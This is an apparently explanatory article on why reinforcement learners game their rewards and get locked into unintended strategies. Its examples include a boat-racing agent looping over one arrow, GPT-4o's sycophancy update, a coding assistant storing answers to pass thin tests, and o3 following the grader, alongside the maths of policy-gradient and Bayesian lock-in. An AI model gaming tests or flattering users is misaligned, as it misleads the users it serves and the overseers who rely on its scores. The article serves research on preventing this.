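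In their boat-racing game, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrows on the track. The trained models shuttled back and forth over one arrow, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game earned only 24 in observed reward. Because the two strategies earned nearly the same reward, this game is closer to a tie than to a case where the feedback rewards the unintended one more.

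These experiments don't show how often training produces gaming in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends against pooling rates that come from different mechanisms, such as exploiting a learned reward and tampering with a test environment.

### Adding a reward that is easier to earn

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. After the update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy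 in check.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because, much like the new reward, it relied on whether people liked the answers.

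OpenAI didn't publish measurements of how much each change contributed, so its explanation is plausible but untested. A learner can also become sycophantic through a separate mechanism, in which it has a wrong model of the people who rate it.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show mathematically how adding a second reward can undermine the first, even when both reward something desirable. In their model, an answer can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for some easier quality, such as being short. One strategy, A, always earns the easy reward and is also correct with probability η. The other, P, earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise earns the reward for correctness with probability ρ. If the designer adds the two rewards together, the averages are

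A: 1 + η
P: 2η + (1 − η)ρ

and A comes out ahead by (1 − η)(1 − ρ). That is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, A earns 1.10 and P earns 1.01, although A is correct 10% of the time and P 91%.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, converges to A from any starting point in this model. Their simulation began with 45% of the weight on P, 5% on A and the rest on a strategy that earns nothing. The weight on P rose at first, but then A took over. A designer who watched only early training would have seen the learner improve.

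They found the same failure in real models when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The answers shrank to about nine tokens. The model solved 14% of the problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 48% for a model trained with the correctness reward alone.

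Giving the easy reward less weight isn't a reliable fix, because the training algorithm GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. If short answers earn a bonus, and all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong but two are short, the rewards differ only by the bonus. After rescaling, a bonus of 0.1 counts as much as a bonus of 1. In a test where the easy reward went to negative answers, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led Qwen3-1.7B to give negative answers almost every time. A weight of 0.1 was harmless for the larger Qwen3-4B.

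To solve this, Li and colleagues give the easy reward only when the answer is also correct. With this rule, Qwen3-1.7B solved 45% of the problems, and its answers were a third shorter than with the correctness reward alone. The proof covers only a simple model with average updates, and the researchers chose the second rewards to produce conflict. The rule also depends on a sound main reward. It wouldn't help the coding assistant, because U passes the tests that would serve as the main reward.

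### Repairing the grader

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from a learning environment with too few constraints. Designers fix a flawed reward by changing what earns reward, for example by adding tests that stored answers fail. They fix the environment by removing a bug or enforcing a rule they had left implicit, for example by making the test file read-only. The distinction isn't sharp, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

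Thin test suites are still common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports finding wrong solutions that pass the tests in three sets of programming tasks: 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. It is also difficult to check whether new tests fix a faulty task. A model used as a judge classified seven faulty tasks as fixed, but running the new tests on both a correct solution and the known wrong one showed that only one was.

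Some repairs block one form of an exploit but leave its mechanism intact. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which rule-makers repeatedly patched the loopholes a model had exploited. Over 100 rounds in five environments, the number of loopholes kept growing. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, the model adapted to the wording of each patch but kept the same underlying exploit. Exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward function itself.

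In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues reported a direct test of retraining the grader in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to reply to patients as a clinical counsellor. The grader was a *reward model*, a second model they had trained to predict which replies psychologists prefer. They estimated the real quality of the replies with MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations. During training, the reward model's score kept rising, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The replies also became formulaic, and the share that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

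Baldo and colleagues had a list of 20 patterns that the reward model seemed to overrate. They used it to build about 15,000 new training pairs, each ranking a reply with none of the patterns above a reply with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples, retrained the reward model and used it to train a counsellor. The reward score rose again, while the MindEval score rose and then fell. Most of the patterns they found this time were not on the original list.

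The retrained reward model agreed with the preferences in a test set 78.61% of the time, compared with 78.48% for the original. Its accuracy on these ordinary examples did not show that it was still exploitable. Reinforcement learning produces replies unlike those examples, and in this case the replies exposed errors that the test set didn't reveal.

This shows that fixing the known faults in a learned grader can leave others for the learner to find, but not that repair always fails. Baldo and colleagues tried one round of retraining, on one task, and only with new pairs whose preferred replies had scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. Those pairs may have passed on faults that nobody had listed. The new patterns were mostly different, which suggests that retraining may have fixed some of the old ones, although some of the difference could be chance. Graders can be exact for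 some tasks, such as sorting, but no program can check whether a reply helps a patient.

Repeated repair may work better than a single round. Baldo and colleagues mainly propose having a language model look for suspicious patterns every five training steps and write penalties for them while training continues. With the original reward model, this raised the MindEval score near the end of training from 3.39 to 3.84. The method can penalise a pattern only after it has appeared, and the evidence for it comes from its developers.

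Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of repair on small models, using a larger model to simulate human raters. In each round they collected ratings of the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model on all the ratings so far, and trained the language model again from its original starting point. The gap between the reward model's scores and the simulated raters' scores shrank each round, but more slowly after the third, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

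When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's language model instead of restarting, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average score from the simulated raters stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though they retrained the reward model each time. They attribute this to the long training, which had left the model's answers with too little variety for further training to improve them.

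## How reward strengthens the strategy already in use

A learner can keep a worse strategy even when the grader scores a better one higher, because reward strengthens whatever the learner has just done, and the learner mostly does what earlier rewards have strengthened.

### Pigeons and a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described an experiment in which a clock fed hungry pigeons at fixed intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned counter-clockwise, and most of the others repeated a movement towards a particular part of the cage, typically five or six times between feeds. According to Steele (2019), one pigeon made its response more than 10,000 times before the habit died out.

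Skinner thought the birds' habits began by accident. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe his account as a positive feedback loop. Food happens to arrive while a bird is turning, so the bird turns more often, and the next delivery is then more likely to arrive during a turn. The food came on a timer regardless of what the bird did, so on this account chance determined which movement became a habit. A test suite that can't distinguish an unintended strategy from the intended one also treats both alike.

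Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and found that their birds behaved much like one another. For about the first two thirds of each interval, the birds did various "interim" activities, then switched to a "terminal" response until the food came. Staddon and Simmelhag found little evidence that accidental pairings with food had produced the terminal responses. They treated variation, which supplies behaviour, and reinforcement, which selects from it, as separate principles. Their hypothesis, stimulus substitution, is roughly that the approach of feeding time signals food and brings out behaviour that food itself would.

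If accidental reinforcement produced the rituals, each bird should develop its own, whereas a built-in reaction to expected food should give all the birds a similar one. Skinner continued to favor accidental reinforcement. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he said that he had repeated the experiment many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable.

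Whichever account is right about pigeons, Skinner's loop does occur in the softmax policy gradient, and there one can calculate how strong it is.

### Why the update favours common strategies

A softmax policy chooses strategy s with probability p(s) = exp(θ(s)) / Z, where θ(s) is the strategy's score and Z is the sum of exp(θ) over all strategies. The policy gradient changes each score in proportion to how fast the average reward r̄ rises as that score increases.

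A small increase in θ(s) raises p(s) at the rate p(s) · (1 − p(s)) and lowers the probability of every other strategy k at the rate p(k) · p(s). Multiplying each change by the reward it affects, and adding them up, gives

∂r̄/∂θ(s) = p(s) · r(s) − p(s) · r̄ = p(s) · (r(s) − r̄).

The difference r(s) − r̄ is the strategy's *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the learner's current average. Each score changes at a rate equal to the strategy's probability times its advantage. Geodesic attributes its "rich-get-richer" results to the probability factor, because when two strategies have the same advantage, the score of the more probable one changes faster.

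### Equal rewards, unequal shares

Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when this update is applied to a fixed set of strategies whose rewards are not all equal, every strategy that earns less than the highest reward loses all its weight in the long run. They also proved that if two of these strategies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the more common one's weight to the rarer one's keeps growing.

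Their proof of the second result takes a few lines. Define v(s) = exp(−θ(s)), so that a common strategy has a small v. By the chain rule,

dv(s)/dt = −(r(s) − r̄) / Z.

The factor p(s) has cancelled. If A and B earn the same reward, v(A) and v(B) therefore fall at the same speed and stay a fixed distance c apart. The ratio of their probabilities is

p(A) / p(B) = v(B) / v(A) = 1 + c / v(A),

which grows as v(A) falls, and v(A) keeps falling for as long as some worse strategy holds any weight.

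The learner in the earlier example of motives began with probability 0.8 on an ineffective strategy, 0.15 on A and 0.05 on B, so the ratio of A to B was 3 to 1. By the time the ineffective strategy had dropped to 0.1, A had about 0.83 and B about 0.07, a ratio of about 12 to 1. When the ineffective strategy was down to 0.01, the ratio was about 39 to 1. The exponential-weights update, which has no factor p(s), would have kept it at 3 to 1.

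Barzdukas and colleagues left open what shares the tied strategies end up with. If one of them starts ahead, it seems to end up with the whole share, though the last part of its climb is very slow. The updates to the scores always add up to zero, so the sum of the scores never changes. The scores of the worse strategies fall without limit, so the score of at least one tied strategy must rise without limit, which means its v goes to zero. Only the leader's v can go to zero, because every other tied strategy's v stays above the leader's by a fixed amount.

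These results use the exact average reward of every strategy. A real learner samples a few attempts at a time, and chance in the sampling can put one of several equally good strategies ahead. Geodesic simulated runs that all started with two equally good strategies at equal probability. The runs ended with different mixtures, depending on which strategy each happened to sample early on, and the mixtures differed more with small batches and large steps. Skinner's explanation of his pigeons' behavior is very similar.

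### A better strategy that starts out rare

Now suppose the designer has improved the tests so that honest solutions always pass (r(I) = 1.0) and stored answers earn 0.8 on average (r(U) = 0.8), but the assistant writes honest solutions only 0.1% of the time (p(I) = 0.001).

With two strategies, write p for p(I) and Δ for the difference in reward, here 0.2. The advantage of I is (1 − p)Δ and the advantage of U is −pΔ. Putting these into the update, the gap between the two scores grows at the rate 2Δp(1 − p), and p itself grows at the rate

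dp/dt = 2Δ · p² · (1 − p)².

The square on p makes the start extremely slow. The time needed to go from p₀ to one half is the integral of 1 / [2Δp²(1 − p)²], which comes to

T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2Δ).

For p₀ = 0.001 and Δ = 0.2, this time is 1,012.8 / 0.4, or about 2,530 units. One update with step size η covers roughly η units, so a step size of 0.1 requires about 25,300 updates. The exponential-weights update would need about 35 units of time.

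The assistant spends nearly all of this time, about 2,260 units, getting from 0.1% to 1% honest solutions. It then takes 240 more to reach 10% and only 33 more to reach half. During the first 2,260 units, its average reward rises from 0.8002 to 0.802, so a designer watching the training curve could easily conclude that learning had finished. If honest solutions start out ten times rarer, the wait is about ten times longer.

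The same arithmetic slows the switch from a good strategy to a bad one with a higher reward. If honest work gets a reward of 0.8 and gaming the tests gets 1, an assistant that games 0.1% of the time at first also takes 2,530 units to game half the time. Geodesic simulated this case and found that when gaming started out rare enough, the learner acquired the honest strategy first. Further training then turned it sharply towards gaming, so a designer who stops training early might never see the change.

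So far, I has been reinforced steadily through its 0.1% share. A learner that samples its attempts reinforces I only when it tries it. The chance that it never tries I in 1,000 attempts is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. Over the 2,530 units, with one attempt per unit, it would try I only about 20 times on average, and much of what it learns about I depends on when those few attempts come.

### A rule that can stop trying for ever

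The slow learner above eventually learns the intended strategy, but some update rules can fail permanently. The simplest example is the *reward-inaction* rule. After an attempt that earns reward, the learner shifts its probabilities towards the strategy it just used. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the assistant starts with an even chance of using I or U, U earns reward every time, and each reward for U halves the probability of I. The learner uses U on its first attempt with probability 1/2, on the second, if it has still not tried I, with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The probability that it never tries I is

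1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … = 0.289.

The probability that the learner never tries the intended strategy, I, does not depend on how much reward I earns. It would be the same if honest solutions earned a thousand times as much, because a learner that never tries them never receives that reward. The unintended strategy, U, also does not have to earn reward every time. If U earned reward only 80% of the time, the unrewarded attempts would give I some extra chances, but the probability that the learner never tries I would still be 0.23.

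Most of the risk comes early, since the product has already fallen to 0.31 after four attempts. A learner that has used U ten times in a row has only about one chance in a thousand of ever trying I. The update rule alone has made I this unlikely, whereas a Bayesian learner might avoid I because it calculated that trying it would lose too much reward.

Whether a learner ever tries the intended strategy depends on how fast the probability of trying it shrinks while the learner keeps using the unintended one. If the successive probabilities add up to a finite number, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … does, the learner may never try it. If they add up to infinity, the learner is certain to try it eventually. For example, if the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of using the unintended strategy on all of the first n attempts is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1), or 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero.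 However, the average wait before the learner first tries the intended strategy is infinite in this case.

### Committal updates

Policy-gradient methods can fail in the same way. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) use the term *committal behaviour* for a learner's quickly becoming almost certain to repeat what it has just tried. They studied the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that corrects for the way the softmax turns scores into probabilities. With exact rewards, it changes each strategy's score at a rate equal to its reward, without the factor p(s), so a rare strategy no longer starts slowly.

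A learner that tries one strategy at a time sees only the reward of the strategy it tried. To keep its reward estimates correct on average, it divides that reward by the probability of trying the strategy, multiplies by the step size, and adds the result to the strategy's score. Because a probability is at most 1, each attempt at a rewarded strategy raises its score by at least the step size times the reward, however common the strategy already is.

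Under the plain softmax update, when the learner samples a strategy with probability p and receives reward r, the strategy's score rises by η · r · (1 − p), where η is the step size. The increase therefore shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. Suppose strategy U pays 0.8, the step size is 1, and a learner starting from even odds uses U ten times in a row. The chance that it tries strategy I on the next attempt is still about 6% under the plain update, but about 0.01% under the natural gradient. Starting from even odds, the natural-gradient learner has a 36% chance of never trying I.

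*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a *committal rate*, which measures how fast a learner's probability of choosing any other action would fall to zero if it sampled the same action forever. If that probability falls like 1/t^α, where t is the number of attempts, the committal rate is α. The rate is 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for the sampled natural gradient, under which the probability falls exponentially.

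They proved that a learner is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate on every worse action is at most 1. This agrees with the sums above, since 1/t is the borderline case. They also proved that the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of settling on any given action, while the plain gradient's shortfall from the best reward goes to zero in probability. A low committal rate isn't enough by itself, since a learner that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

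For a broad class of rules, Mei and colleagues showed that a learner without outside information about which actions are good can't both be sure of reaching the best one and approach its final choice faster than 1/t. They suggest this trade-off explains why popular algorithms such as PPO, which they regard as descended from the natural gradient, give very different results from different random seeds. Running several copies and keeping the best one makes failure rarer. If one run gets stuck 22% of the time, five independent runs all get stuck about 0.05% of the time. That helps only if the grader scores the intended strategy above the unintended one. If it scores the unintended one higher, keeping the highest-scoring run makes that strategy more likely.

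### Baselines and forced exploration

A natural-gradient learner's *baseline*, a number it subtracts from each reward before updating, also affects whether it gets stuck. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing noise. Chung and colleagues showed that baselines also change which strategy the learner settles on.

One study used a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, even the action with reward 0 counts as a success, because 0 − (−1) = 1, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat it. In 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action at three increasing step sizes. For a learner that starts with a 27% chance of choosing the better action and uses a step size of 1, the study's formula gives at least a 55% chance of choosing the worse one forever. Any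 fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, since every attempt then moves the learner towards the better action.

A good baseline depends on rewards that the learner may not know. For a choice among three actions paying 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues proved that the baseline with the least noise could lead the learner to the action worth 0.7, while a baseline between 0.7 and 1 always led it to the best action. They saw similar effects in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, where goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 lay next to the starting room and a goal worth 1 lay in the farthest room. Lower baselines made the agent settle on a fixed route sooner and earn less, and with one of them it got stuck on behaviour that reached no goal in time.

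A more practical baseline is the learner's current average reward, r̄. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, with this baseline and suitable step sizes, the sampled natural gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, even with noisy rewards. When the learner almost always uses U, its average reward nearly equals U's reward, so another success for U gives almost no further push toward it. This baseline lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1.

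Reaching the best action can still take a very long time. In a simulation from the same paper, the learner chose among 20 actions, with 88% of its weight on an action with a reward of 0.95, while the best action had a reward of 0.97. The average reward stayed close to 0.95 for about 8 million updates before the learner found the best action. The proof also assumes that the learner has access to its true average reward, but in practice the learner has to estimate it.

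Another remedy is to make the learner try actions it wouldn't otherwise choose. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient reaches the best action, whatever the baseline, if a separate rule picks the attempts and gives every action a minimum probability that falls more slowly than 1/√t. The coding assistant's designer could make a small share of attempts honest solutions, perhaps by prompting for them, and correct the update for the changed sampling. This requires the designer to be able to produce I. Wider exploration also helps whichever strategy the grader scores higher, so with a leaky test suite it may help the assistant find U.

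### When a rare habit spreads across tasks

The probability factor strongly favors a common strategy within one task, but a rare habit that helps in many tasks may overcome that advantage. A toy model from 2026 applies this idea to reward-seeking reasoning, in which a learner thinks about what will earn reward and acts on it.

The model sorts every attempt into reward-seeking or not. In one environment, meaning one kind of task, let q be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S the average reward of such attempts and L the average reward of all others. The average reward is

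q · S + (1 − q) · L.

L is "local skill", know-how that works in that environment and may not carry over to others. Training changes all three quantities, and each is a logistic function of its own hidden score. If the scores follow the gradient, they move at these rates, each multiplied by a constant for how easily it is learned:

- for q, q(1 − q)(S − L)
- for S, qS(1 − S)
- for L, (1 − q)L(1 − L)

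Suppose reward-seeking starts out more successful but rare, with q = 0.01, S = 0.6 and L = 0.4, and that all three constants are 1. The score for L then rises at a rate of 0.238 and the score for q at 0.002, about 120 times slower. The learner will probably get good at the task in the ordinary way before it does much reward-seeking, and the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears as L catches up with S.

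Reward-seeking can take over when a model is trained in more environments. Knowing how to sort a list doesn't help much with writing a compiler, but the habit of working out what the grader checks may help with both. Suppose updates to q carry over fully between environments and add up, while updates to L don't carry over at all. With 200 environments, the total update to q is then about 0.4, while the update to L is still 0.238. The smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over is the "critical diversity", which is larger when q starts smaller.

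The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, in which starting values varied and learning carried over better between similar tasks. The critical numbers themselves mean little because the simulation adjusted the distances between environments to keep those numbers manageable.

The model makes several assumptions that its author calls strong and unrealistic. It treats reward-seeking as a yes-or-no property of an attempt and as a single quantity within the learner, adds up transfer between environments linearly, and lets reward-seeking skill and local skill develop separately. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because knowing what a compiler test checks doesn't by itself produce a compiler. If reward-seeking attempts also benefit from local skill, reward-seeking spreads more easily, because it keeps its advantage as L improves. If they add nothing to local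 skill, S equals L and there is no reason for q to rise. The model also leaves out the effort or resources needed to learn or use either skill.

Højmark and colleagues reported that o3 increasingly tended to follow the grader over the course of training, which is the kind of change the theoretical model describes. Their result doesn't test that model, since nobody measured the skill gap or varied the number of environments. A better test would use a small language model whose skills and transfer researchers could set and measure.

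### From a few strategies to a large network

All of these results assume a short list of strategies, each with its own score. A large network has no such list, and its strategies share parameters, so an update after one attempt also changes how likely the others are and how well they work. Practice on U might teach the assistant enough programming to make I succeed more often, or it might make I harder to reach. The figure of 2,530 time units therefore shows how strongly a small starting probability can slow the update, but it doesn't predict how long any training run will take.

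The extreme forms of lock-in also require particular update rules. Under a group-based algorithm such as GRPO, if all eight attempts in a group use U and all pass, their advantages are zero, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages them. Such a group doesn't cause U to crowd out I, but the learner also finds out nothing about I. Mei and colleagues proved their results for rewards without noise, and they left open how limits on update size, or penalties that keep behaviour varied, affect the risk of getting stuck. Chung and colleagues point out that a bonus for varied behaviour may prevent premature commitment, but also keeps the learner from committing fully to the best strategy.

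Some evidence from real networks suggests that starting shares matter. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on examples from three built-in strategies. Each strategy had a cutoff year of 2024, 2025 or 2026, and it answered questions labelled up to that year and refused those with later labels. The 2024 strategy supplied 80% of the examples, the 2025 strategy 15% and the 2026 strategy 5%. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 strategies answer equally well. The 2025 strategy rose to 81%, so it led the 2026 strategy by more than 4 to 1, up from 3 to 1 in the examples.

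That is the direction the theorem predicts, although the model may not have copied the starting ratio exactly. When the researchers next rewarded the answers that only the 2026 strategy gives to questions labelled 2026, that strategy rose from at most 19% to 96% within 500 steps. A better strategy with a few per cent of the weight can evidently become dominant quickly in a network of this size. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a better strategy that starts at 0.1% or less, and the researchers had deliberately built the strategies into the model.

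Geodesic suggests testing the effect on an ordinary habit that doesn't affect the reward, such as calling software bugs goblins. Researchers could train several copies of a model to do this at different rates, put them all through the same reinforcement learning, and compare how often each does it afterwards.

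## Why a Bayesian learner can stop testing alternatives

The learners in the previous section stopped trying I because of how their update rules work. A Bayesian learner can choose to stop. Even if it updates its beliefs correctly and always chooses the course of action with the highest expected reward, it can keep the worse strategy forever, because it expects to lose more reward by trying the other one than it would gain.

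### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose the coding assistant works in rounds, each a large batch of problems. Storing answers (U) always earns 0.6 a round. Writing honest solutions (I) earns either 0.9 every round or 0.1 every round, depending on how good the assistant is at the problems, and one round of honest work reveals which. Let q be the probability the assistant assigns to the 0.9 case.

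An assistant that ignores the future expects 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) from I. That reaches 0.6 only if q is at least 62.5%.

Now suppose the assistant *discounts* the future, so that a reward in the next round counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, a reward in the round after that for 0.81, and so on. Using U for ever is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. If the assistant tries I and finds the good case, it keeps I, which is worth 9. If it finds the bad case, it earns 0.1 once and goes back to U, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. So a trial pays if

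9q + 5.5(1 − q) ≥ 6,

which means that q must be at least 1/7, or 14.3%.

An assistant with q = 0.1 therefore uses U. The rewards from U are equally probable whether I is good or bad, so Bayes' rule leaves q at 0.1, and the assistant chooses U again in the next round. It never tries I, although a single trial would show whether I is good.

The decision is correct on average. Take 100 assistants in this position whose beliefs are accurate. If all of them tried I, ten would gain 3 each and ninety would lose 0.5 each, for a total loss of 15. But because they don't try it, the ten for which I is better never find out. Their designer might have accepted a few bad rounds to get honest code, but the assistant's calculation doesn't include that preference.

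### Unlucky early trials

A learner can also start by testing I and then stop too soon. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a shop that sets its prices optimally may never learn which price is best. The shop chooses between two prices, doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each, and discounts future profits. This is a *two-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. Each option, or arm, pays out with an unknown probability, and the learner finds out about an arm only by playing it. With positive probability, the shop has bad luck with the better price, gives it up, and charges the worse price forever.

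The coding assistant does the same if each round is a single problem. Suppose an honest solution passes with probability 0.9 in the good case and 0.1 in the bad case, a pass earns 1, U still earns 0.6 for certain, and the discount is 0.9. The assistant starts with q = 0.5. Each pass multiplies the odds of the good case by 9 and each fail divides them by 9, so q falls to 0.1 as soon as fails outnumber passes by one. When q is below 0.143, even a trial that settled the question would not be worth making, and a noisy trial is worth less. The assistant therefore switches to U and never goes back.

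If the good case is true, the probability that fails ever outnumber passes by one is 0.1/0.9, or 11%. Nearly all of that comes from the first attempt, which fails 10% of the time. An assistant with a discount of 0.99 keeps trying until fails outnumber passes by two, which has probability (0.1/0.9)², or 1.2%. A more patient assistant makes this mistake less often, but any fixed discount below 1 leaves some chance of it.

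### Beliefs that no experience contradicts

The assistant with q = 0.1 was uncertain, perhaps reasonably. Game theorists have a concept that also covers learners who are wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a *self-confirming equilibrium* as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while the players keep to their strategies. Their beliefs about what would happen if they played differently can be false, and the players can repeat the game forever without seeing anything that contradicts those beliefs.

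Suppose the assistant is sure that its reviewer rejects every program longer than 50 lines, although the reviewer has no such rule. For hard problems it submits short programs that store the answers, and the reviewer, who only runs the tests, accepts them. The assistant predicts the reviewer's response to short programs perfectly and never submits a long one, so it doesn't discover its mistake. The designer could correct the mistake by showing the assistant what happens to long programs that other people submit, since the assistant would then learn this without having to submit one itself.

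### Dogmatic priors

A Bayesian learner can stop testing alternatives even if its prior is broad enough that it always gives some weight to the possibility that an alternative is better. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which studies AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some weight to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. AIXI is impossible to build, but it is a useful test of what Bayesian reasoning can guarantee. Its prior depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs describing each environment. If such an agent only predicts, this choice changes its number of errors by at most a constant, but there is no such guarantee when it acts.

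Their argument takes any strategy that a computer could carry out, such as U, and builds a prior that holds the agent to it. On a scale where the worst possible future is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, it goes as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior, and add an environment called "hell". Hell matches the ordinary prior's predictions exactly for as long as the agent uses U, and pays nothing for ever after the agent does anything else.
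2. Give the ordinary prior a weight of ε for every 1 given to hell, where ε is a small number.
3. While the agent uses U, hell and the ordinary prior predict the same observations equally well, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Any departure from U is therefore worth at most ε / (1 + ε), so the agent keeps U as long as it expects U to be worth more than ε.

With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns hell a probability of 91% and expects a value of at most 0.09 from any other strategy. The coding assistant would keep U at a much lower probability. If U is worth 0.6 and I is worth 0.9 unless hell is real, the assistant keeps U whenever it thinks hell is more than one-third likely. A more patient assistant would have the same threshold, because the feared punishment lasts as long as the hoped-for gain.

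The hypotheses here include every computable environment, so the problem is different from that of a learner whose hypotheses leave out the truth. Leike and Hutter's agent correctly learns what its own strategy, U, will earn, but never gets evidence about anything else. They note that in a bandit problem such a prior can hold the agent to any arm with a nonzero average reward. When the agent has to predict a sequence of binary digits, the prior can hold it to a strategy that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for other Bayesian mixtures.

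Leike and Hutter agree that such a prior is unnatural, but they found no satisfactory way to rule it out. One could require that the ordinary machine and the one behind the dogmatic prior can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most four extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to describe the favoured strategy, but that description is short if the strategy is simple. In any case, the test only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

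Some agents avoid this problem. An agent that looks only one step ahead ignores the threat of hell and succeeds at predicting sequences. The Bayes-optimal agent eventually performs as well as possible if it looks further and further ahead without limit, and if its hypotheses include only environments where it can always get back to where it was, so that no mistake is permanent.

### What it costs to keep testing

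A designer can force the learner to explore. If the assistant with q = 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 has to use I in one round out of a hundred, the first such round settles the question. The assistant estimates that the trial is worth 5.85 and using U is worth 6, so it expects to lose 0.15. The loss is much larger where a mistake can be permanent. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that adds bouts of exploration to Bayesian choice. Its average performance approaches the best possible under any universal prior, but to achieve this it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

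In the testing example, the threshold for trying I falls as the learner becomes more patient, from 14.3% at a discount of 0.9 to 1.6% at 0.99 and 0.17% at 0.999. But it rises quickly if the benefits of I are slow to appear. Suppose that honest work earns 0.1 for the first three rounds in both cases, while the assistant practises, and starts to earn 0.9 in the good case only in the fourth. The assistant then doesn't learn which case holds until the fourth round, and the threshold at a discount of 0.9 rises to 67%.

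An optimistic learner acts as if each option were as good as the evidence still allows. The best-known optimistic method, *upper confidence bound* (UCB), adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries that option more often. An optimistic assistant would treat I as worth 0.9 until it learned otherwise, and would try it immediately however small q was. If it had ten untried strategies, all bad, it would lose 0.5 on each. An optimistic learner would also explore despite a dogmatic prior because it disregards the possibility of hell, but this means it would go directly to hell if hell were real.

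*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. The learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The assistant with q = 0.1 would try I with probability 0.1 in each round, so it would almost certainly try it eventually. The assistant estimates that this plan is worth 5.92, so it expects to lose less than it would by trying I immediately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends posterior sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failures, including the dogmatic prior.

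Posterior sampling can be slow to try a better option. Sellke (2026) proved in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that it chooses a worse option at most twice as often, on average, as any other method would. The assistant's case reaches this limit. An assistant that tries I at once makes a mistake only if I is bad, so it makes 0.9 mistakes on average. One that uses posterior sampling averages 1.8, which is the same 0.9 plus the 10% chance that I is good multiplied by the nine rounds it spends on U, on average, before trying I. An assistant that never tries I averages 0.1 mistakes every round, indefinitely. But Sellke's guarantee averages over the learner's own prior, so it offers little protection if that prior is badly wrong.

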